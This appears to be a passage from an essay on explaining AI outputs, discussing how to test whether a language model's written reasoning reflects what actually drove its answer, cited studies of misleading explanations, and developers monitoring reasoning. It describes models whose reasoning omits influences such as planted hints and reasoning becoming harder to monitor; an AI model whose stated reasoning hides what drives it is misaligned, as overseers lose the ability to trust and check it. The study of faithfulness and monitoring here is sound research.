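Researchers can look for influences that r omits by changing x. They might add a note to a multiple-choice question suggesting that the answer is B. If the model chooses B more often with the note than without it, the note had an effect, and they can count how often r mentions it. They can test whether the answer depends on the reasoning by changing r and letting the model continue. Suppose the model is calculating (4 + 17)·2 + 7 and has written that the sum in brackets is 21. If the researchers replace 21 with 22 and the answer changes from 49 to 51, the model used the written step. If the answer stays at 49, the model may have ignored the step or corrected the mistake.

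Reasoning can pass the second test and fail the first. The note may lead the model to write only arguments that favour B, and these arguments may then produce the answer. Every written step affects the answer, but the reader never learns that the note led the model to argue for B.

Afroogh and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues' finding that written reasoning often fails to capture the process behind a model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues also showed, in their experiment with "spider" and "ant", that an answer can depend on an unwritten step. But the model wrote out no reasoning in that experiment, so the result doesn't measure how often written reasoning omits such a step.

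Afroogh and colleagues report a study of news verification in which 25% of GPT-4's explanations gave incorrect reasons for correct labels. They also mention mathematical solutions that reach the right answer through false or unnecessary steps. These findings show that the reasons were bad, but the model may still have used them, in which case the explanations accurately report why it answered as it did.

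Well-written explanations can make errors harder to notice. In a study of GPT-4's recommendations for brain imaging, also reported by Afroogh and colleagues, the model rarely signalled uncertainty. Readers took its detailed, fluent explanations as a sign of competence and deferred to it even when it was wrong.

Developers also read a model's written reasoning to watch for unwanted behaviour, which works only if the reasoning shows what the model is doing. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

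When a model acts as an agent, by running programs or calling other services, some evidence about its behavior doesn't depend on what it writes about itself. Afroogh and colleagues recommend audit trails that nobody can alter afterwards. People can use these trails to check the model's account of what it did, but not its account of why.

### What remains of the form

An explainer that returns a surrogate or a set of relevance scores still has the full form E(f, x). Under Rudin's argument, an explanation that stands in for f should also state where it applies and how wrong it can be.

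If the model is readable, E doesn't have to build a second model. It can select the part of f that applies to x, such as one path through a tree, and remove anything irrelevant. E can produce a full set of annotations without x, but it needs the program and not just the function.

With written reasoning, we can still define E(f, x) = r, so the explanation has the right type, but the explainer is no longer independent of the model. Running LIME never changes what f returns, whereas preventing a language model from writing out its reasoning may change its answer. Training that changes how the model answers can also change how it explains itself, because the same parameters produce both. If the model picks its words at random, the same f and x can yield different reasoning each time, so E also needs the random choices as an argument.

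A separate explainer can still examine such a model by treating the written reasoning as part of the input. The explainer is then E(h, (x, r)), where x is the question, r is the reasoning, and h is the step from both to the answer. Deleting one sentence of r and running h again gives that sentence a removal score. This raises the usual difficulties about what to put in the sentence's place.
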